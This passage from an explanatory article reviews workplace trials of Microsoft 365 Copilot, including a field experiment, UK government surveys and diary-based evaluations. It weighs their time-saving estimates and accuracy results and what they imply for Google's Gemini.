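The third column covers everyone who was supposed to receive a license, including the 10% who never used Copilot. The last column estimates the effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks. In effect, the researchers divided the average saving by the increase in the share of regular users that the licenses caused, which works out at about 36 percentage points:

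1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This calculation credits the whole saving to regular users. If lighter users saved time too, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer estimate of the time saved when an employer hands out licenses.

The size of the saving also depends on how researchers define email time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier Microsoft analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, measured time spent reading emails and found that Copilot users saved 18%, or a little over half an hour a week.

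Dillon and colleagues instead measured whole Outlook sessions, which continue through gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails. Someone who opens one email every ten minutes could therefore seem to spend all morning on email. Part of the 3.6 hours may come from people checking their inbox in fewer, longer blocks rather than from faster reading and writing. That can still be useful because it leaves more uninterrupted time for other work.

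The results for documents are weaker, but more relevant to Gemini in Docs. Among 1,910 regular Word users, a Copilot license shortened the average time from starting to completing a document with several authors by about 42 hours (14%), from 288 hours. For documents written by one person, the researchers found no clear change, although a saving of up to about 9% is within the margin of error.

These hours are elapsed time, including nights and time spent on other work. A writer could cut drafting from three hours to one and still finish on the same day, so the measure may miss some time savings.

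The time saved on documents was far smaller than in an earlier laboratory experiment. Dillon and colleagues point out that people in such experiments work on one task that suits AI, while people at work must work out for themselves where it helps. Google's 100-cell test also involved a single task that suits AI.

The researchers didn't analyze Excel or PowerPoint, where people used Copilot less, so the trial doesn't show whether Copilot saves time in the apps most similar to Sheets and Slides.

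### The UK government trials

The UK's Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Twelve government organizations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from October to December 2024, and 7,115 users answered a survey near the end.

Respondents estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the highest range as 60 minutes. The result depends on how well people can guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot. Satisfied users may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

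*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) looked at individual tasks. The department had 1,000 licenses and was one of the 12 organizations in the larger trial, so its results are not fully independent of that trial's. For one week, 300 employees recorded in diaries what they used Copilot for and estimated how long each task would have taken without it.

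The evaluators then corrected the estimates, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, an employee might spend one hour making slides with Copilot and estimate that the work would have taken two hours without it. That counts as one hour saved if they use the slides, but one hour lost if they throw them away.

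The evaluators also timed six people with Copilot and five without it on set tasks. An analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot. The table shows both sets of results, with times in minutes and seconds:

| Task | Hours saved in diaries, before → after correction | Timed task, with Copilot / without | Accuracy, with Copilot / without |
|---|---|---|---|
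| Data analysis | 2.0 → 0.6 | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 → 0 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Summarizing research or reports | 1.6 → 0.8 | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 → 0.2 | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |

Copilot did best at summarizing, saving time in both measurements and giving more accurate results. For presentations, the diaries first showed a saving of 0.8 hours, but it disappeared after the corrections. In the timed task, people with Copilot finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate. If fixing the slides took more than eight minutes, the work would have taken more time overall with Copilot.

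Employees reported a time saving on data analysis even after the corrections, but in the timed Excel task people with Copilot were slower and less accurate. Only 11 people took part in the timed tasks, so differences in their skills could explain much of this result. It is still a good reason not to rely on the diary figures for spreadsheets.

Employees also reported in the diaries that, when they had used Copilot, emails took less time to check in 51% of cases and presentations took more time to check in 30%. This fits the invented spreadsheet example, in which the gain depends heavily on how quickly a person can confirm that the result is right.

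The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Some employees used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed that its users were any more productive.

The features may also speed up individual tasks without shortening a person's working week. Dillon and colleagues cite follow-up research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that widespread use of AI chatbots at work had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

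### What carries over to Gemini

The exact numbers from the Copilot studies don't apply to Gemini, which is a different product with newer models. The spreadsheet results are probably the most out of date. Gemini's SpreadsheetBench score in March 2026 was more than three times Copilot's from 2024. The test conditions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Gemini would do better than Copilot did in the department's Excel task.

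The time saved on email is also weak evidence of how much time Gemini saves when people draft in Docs or build a deck in Slides. It is more relevant to Ask Gemini in Drive and AI Overviews, which help people find and summarize information. Together with the timed summaries, it suggests that these features may be the most likely to save time.

Other findings depend more on people and workplaces than on the model. People will probably still misjudge their own savings, discard some drafts and do extra tasks because Gemini makes them possible. Colleagues will still have to agree before a team can shorten its meetings or change who writes what.

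Time savings may also depend heavily on the employer. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, the average worker with a license used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use of Copilot better than industry or previous work habits did. The time saved at one company may therefore be a poor guide to what another would save, even with the same software.

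A company can test whether Gemini saves it time by picking a routine task, such as a monthly report, and randomly choosing who uses Gemini for it. It should time the work from the first prompt to the version the team uses, including retries, corrections and discarded drafts. Someone who doesn't know which reports involved Gemini should then check them for errors, so that a faster but worse report doesn't count as a saving.
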